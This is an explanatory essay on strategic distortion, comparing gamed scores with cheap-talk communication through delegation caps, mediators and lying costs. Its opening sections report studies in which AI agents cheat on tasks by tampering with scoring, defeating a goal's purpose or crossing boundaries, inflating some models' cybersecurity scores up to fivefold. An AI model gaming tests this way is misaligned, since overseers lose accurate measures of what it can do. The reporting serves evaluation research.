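The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. The tracker covers 20 models and averages the share of runs with cheating over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that the company ran each variant five times.

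| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates. The differences are large enough to matter when comparing models by their scores, but they don't measure the cost of gaming or a model's ability to do it. A model may cheat rarely because it can't find a shortcut, because its developer trained it not to take one, or because it predicts that cheating would be detected. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, treats its cheating figures as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases.

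A quadratic cost also fits this kind of cheating poorly, because it implies that every agent distorts at least slightly. Tampering with a test is a single large step, more like a borrower's decision whether to reach a pass mark.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) comes closer to varying the cost of gaming. The study tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold, so subtracting the average inflation of 15.4 points from every score would leave the comparison between models badly wrong.

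The strictest instructions listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure. Cheating fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although it rose for four models, and some of the remaining cheating shifted to other methods. The fall suggests that penalties can work, but the list may also have helped by making the rules clearer. Because only one penalty was announced, the results can't show how the cost of gaming rises with the amount of distortion.

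A better test would resemble the Kenyan experiment. Researchers could train copies of a model with different rewards for a harmless feature, such as answer length, and measure how much that feature changed in each copy. If the KL analogy holds, doubling the reward per word should double the change in length, and so should halving the KL penalty.

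## Score gaming and cheap talk measured on one scale

A borrower who moves debt between cards and a manager who inflates a budget request both distort what a designer sees, but the designer's losses differ. Those losses depend on what the agent wants, how much distortion costs the agent and what the designer can't observe.

| Case | What the agent wants | Cost of distortion | Hidden from the designer | What is lost | What commitment to a decision rule buys |
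|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, equal gaming ability | The highest decision | d²/(2γ), with the same γ for everyone | Natural level | Effort | Less waste, but no more accuracy |
| Score, unequal gaming ability | The highest decision | d²/(2γ), with a different γ for each agent | Natural level and γ | Information and effort | Less waste and usually a little accuracy, but a lot if worse agents game more |
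| Raised pass mark, equal gaming ability | To pass | d²/(2γ) | Natural level | Effort by qualified agents | Very little, because the designer has no reason to change the mark afterwards |
| Free messages | An action of θ + b | Nothing | θ | Information | A large gain in accuracy |
| Messages with a lying cost and no highest claim | An action of θ + b | c(m − θ)² | θ | Effort | No more accuracy |

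Information is lost in only two of these cases, when agents differ in gaming ability and when messages are free. The unexplained share measures both losses on the same scale.

### Equal losses with different causes

Suppose true quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The share that cheap talk leaves unexplained then depends only on the bias b. For a score with one feature and uncorrelated traits, it depends only on the susceptibility k. The fixed-point weight β solves k²β³ + β = 1 and leaves a share of 1 − β, so a score loses a share s when:

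k² = s/(1 − s)³

The last column is an original calculation that uses this formula to find the score that loses as much as cheap talk does.

| Bias b | Share unexplained by cheap talk | Susceptibility k with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.99 |
| 0.12 | 0.42 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | 0.73 | 6.1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | None |

A manager who wants $80,000 too much on a scale of $1 million therefore causes about the same loss as a score with a k of 1, but the errors affect different people. With cheap talk, managers who need $400,000 and $950,000 both receive $673,000, though managers with the same need always receive the same budget. With a score, agents of the same quality can get very different decisions. If gaming ability is also spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the stakes are 1, the best and worst gamers of equal quality receive decisions 0.47 apart, almost half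 the full range of quality.

A designer who could observe each agent's gaming ability would lose no information. In the cheap-talk case, head office already knows the manager's bias but still loses information, because the manager exaggerates more when head office subtracts the bias.

### The best rule for a receiver who can commit

Now suppose head office can promise in advance how it will respond to each message. Messages are free, so the manager sends whichever one brings the budget closest to θ + b. Any rule therefore amounts to letting the manager choose from a menu of budgets. Economists call the search for the best menu *optimal delegation*, a problem Bengt Holmström posed in his 1977 dissertation.

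The simplest menu contains every possible budget. The manager always takes b too much, and head office loses b². Head office can do better by setting a cap C. A manager who needs less than C − b still takes θ + b, and everyone else takes C. The expected loss is:

loss = (C − b)b² + (b³ + (1 − C)³)/3

The first part comes from managers below the cap, each of whom costs head office b². The second comes from managers at the cap, who receive up to b too much or up to 1 − C too little. Raising the cap slightly changes the loss at a rate of b² − (1 − C)², which is zero when C = 1 − b. With this cap:

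loss = (1 − 2b)b² + 2b³/3 = b² − 4b³/3

unexplained share = 12b² − 16b³

When b is 0.08, the cap is $920,000 and the share is 0.069. Managers who need up to $840,000 take $80,000 more than they need. Those who need more than $840,000 all receive $920,000, which is the average need in that group.

Leaving a gap in the menu below the cap would make things worse. Managers whose preferred budget fell in the lower half of the gap would move down to its bottom edge, and those in the upper half would move up to its top edge. These moves cancel out, so managers would still take b too much on average, but a gap of width g would add g²/12 to the average loss for the managers it affected. A cap helps because it lowers budgets that are too high, whereas a minimum budget would only raise them further above what managers need.

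Jain and Roy (2026), in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*, turn this argument into a full proof. Melumad and Shibano (1991), in *Communication in Settings with No Transfers*, had already proved the result for rules without randomness, and Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, prove that random rules can't do better. When b is 1/2 or more, the best rule is to provide $500,000 whatever the manager says.

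The manager also gains from the cap. Only managers who need more than $840,000 get less than they want, so the manager's expected loss is 8b³/3, or 0.0014, compared with 0.033 under cheap talk. Melumad and Shibano show that when the disagreement is large enough, communication can help the decision maker and harm the informed party. This doesn't happen when the bias is constant and needs are evenly spread. The manager then prefers the cap to no communication at any bias below 1/2.

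### What commitment is worth in each model

Ball's three degrees of commitment have close counterparts in cheap talk. The counterpart of the scoring intermediary is a neutral mediator, who hears the manager's message and recommends a budget that head office may reject. Ball notes that the two differ in that a mediator hears costless reports, while a scorer observes features that are costly to distort.

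The best mediator adds noise to the recommendations and leaves an unexplained share of 4b(1 − b). The table compares the three degrees at a bias of 0.08 and a susceptibility of 1, where the losses without commitment are almost equal.

| Degree of commitment | Cheap talk, b = 0.08 | Linear score, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.316 | 0.318 |
| To how information is passed on | 0.294 | 0.318 |
| To the decision | 0.069 | 0.289 |

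Full commitment removes 78 per cent of the loss in cheap talk but only 9 per cent in the score. Goltsman and colleagues find that when the bias b is below 1/8, the two sides can achieve the mediator's small gain without a mediator, by talking to each other in two rounds. Jain and Roy show that at certain levels of bias, such as 1/8 and 1/18, a single message does as well as the best mediator.

Splitting the remaining error into lost information and misuse helps explain the difference. Under the cap, lost information accounts for 0.004 of the 0.069, because head office can work out any need below $840,000 exactly by subtracting $80,000 from what the manager takes. The other 0.065 is misuse, because head office has promised to pay the extra $80,000 anyway. Under the committed score, lost information accounts for 0.258 of the 0.289 and misuse for 0.031.

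The two promises also work in opposite ways. Head office promises to give in to a known exaggeration, and in return gets detailed information it couldn't otherwise get. The score designer promises to respond less than the data justify, but some hidden differences in gaming ability still affect the feature at any weight above zero.

The contrast is even greater when the conflict is small. At a bias b of 0.01, a cap reduces the unexplained share from 0.040 to 0.0012, or by 97 per cent. At a k of 0.1, commitment reduces the share a score leaves unexplained from 0.0097 to 0.0096, or by about 1 per cent. For small b, the unexplained share is roughly 4b with free messages and 12b² with a cap. For small k, the share a score leaves unexplained is roughly k² with or without commitment.

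Commitment can be just as valuable for a score if worse agents are much better at gaming it, as Frankel and Kartik show.

Committing to a cap can also change what headquarters wants the manager to know. In one of Jain and Roy's examples, a regional manager's bias is 0.025 if demand is weak and 0.26 if it is strong, with an average of 0.08. Neither side knows demand in advance, but headquarters can commission a public forecast. If headquarters cannot commit to a rule, its best choice is a deliberately vague forecast, which leaves the manager with an expected bias of either 0.027 or 0.146. A precise forecast would sometimes reveal strong demand, and the manager's messages would then convey no information. If headquarters can commit to a cap, its best choice is no forecast, and its expected loss is 72 per cent lower.

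### The effect of allowing only linear rules

The comparison is uneven because the score has to be linear, while head office can use any rule. This freedom makes little difference with cheap talk. A linear rule that grants every request leaves a share of 0.077, compared with 0.069 under the best cap.

The restriction matters more for the score. If quality and gaming ability are both spread evenly, the best curve fitted to the data at the linear fixed point would leave 0.307 unexplained, compared with 0.318 for the best line. That calculation holds agents' behaviour fixed, but they would respond if the designer used the curve.

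A committed designer might gain far more from a nonlinear rule. If quality is evenly spread, Ball's rule that accepts only two values of the feature would leave a share of 0.25 for any k, while the best linear rule leaves 0.289 when k is 1 and 0.77 when k is 10. The two-value rule isn't realistic, but the gain from commitment may still be much larger than the 9 per cent for linear scores.

### Agents who always want a higher decision

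A manager who wants $250,000 too much conveys nothing with free messages. A borrower always prefers a higher score, without limit, yet a score with a k of 1 still explains 68 per cent of the variation in quality.

Commitment alone couldn't produce this result if messages were free, because every borrower would choose the highest decision on any menu, whatever their true quality. A feature that is costly to distort works because a borrower with a higher natural level has to distort it less to reach any given measurement.

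The strength of an agent's desire also has different effects in the two models. Higher stakes make a score less informative. But if a manager cared ten times as much about the budget and still wanted the same amount, cheap talk would convey exactly as much as before. The boundaries between messages depend on which of two budgets is closer to what the manager wants, and multiplying the manager's loss from each by ten doesn't change that.

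Free messages can therefore be more informative than a costly feature when preferences nearly agree. At a bias of 0.01, cheap talk leaves a share of 0.04, less than a fixed-point score does at any k above about 0.21. Whether a designer should ask an expert or measure a feature that people can game depends on how far the expert's preferences differ from the designer's and how much gaming ability varies.

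### When costs do more harm than good

Lying costs make it possible to learn from people who always want more, but they don't always leave the two sides better off overall. The table compares arrangements for a bias of 0.08 and needs spread evenly from 0 to 1. The rows with a lying cost assume that claims have no upper limit, and their figures come from solving Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani's equation. The totals are an original calculation that counts both sides' losses equally.

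| Arrangement | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss, including lying costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.173 |
| Free messages | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.059 |
| Lying cost c = 0.5 | 0 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| Lying cost c = 0.05 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Lying cost c = 0.005 | 0 | 0.072 | 0.072 |
| Committed cap, free messages | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.007 |

The receiver learns everything at any positive lying cost c, but the sender is better off than with free messages only if c is above about 0.15. Between about 0.023 and 0.15, the sender is worse off, but the receiver gains more than the sender loses. Below 0.023, the waste exceeds the benefit of better information, so the two together would do better if lying cost nothing.

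A cap on claims limits this waste but loses some information. When c is 0.05 and requests are capped at $1 million, the sender does about as well as with free messages, and the receiver still does better. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) studies senders who can combine free messages with costly ones. He describes a class of equilibria in which the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk as the cost of misreporting shrinks, so very small costs do little good or harm in those equilibria.

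Higher costs can hurt the receiver if they tie reports to a private standard, as in Bertomeu's example with normal distributions. There, the receiver loses information because of the standard's hidden error, not the sender's bias, much as a score loses information because of hidden differences in gaming ability. A larger bias only makes the sender waste more on inflating the report.

The sender and receiver can therefore disagree about enforcement. Bertomeu finds that when the bias is small, both prefer weak enforcement and an accurate standard. When the bias is moderate, they still agree on accuracy, but the sender prefers strict enforcement because it reduces wasteful inflation of the report. When the bias is large, the sender also prefers a less accurate standard, because the receiver then puts less weight on the report and the sender has less reason to inflate it.
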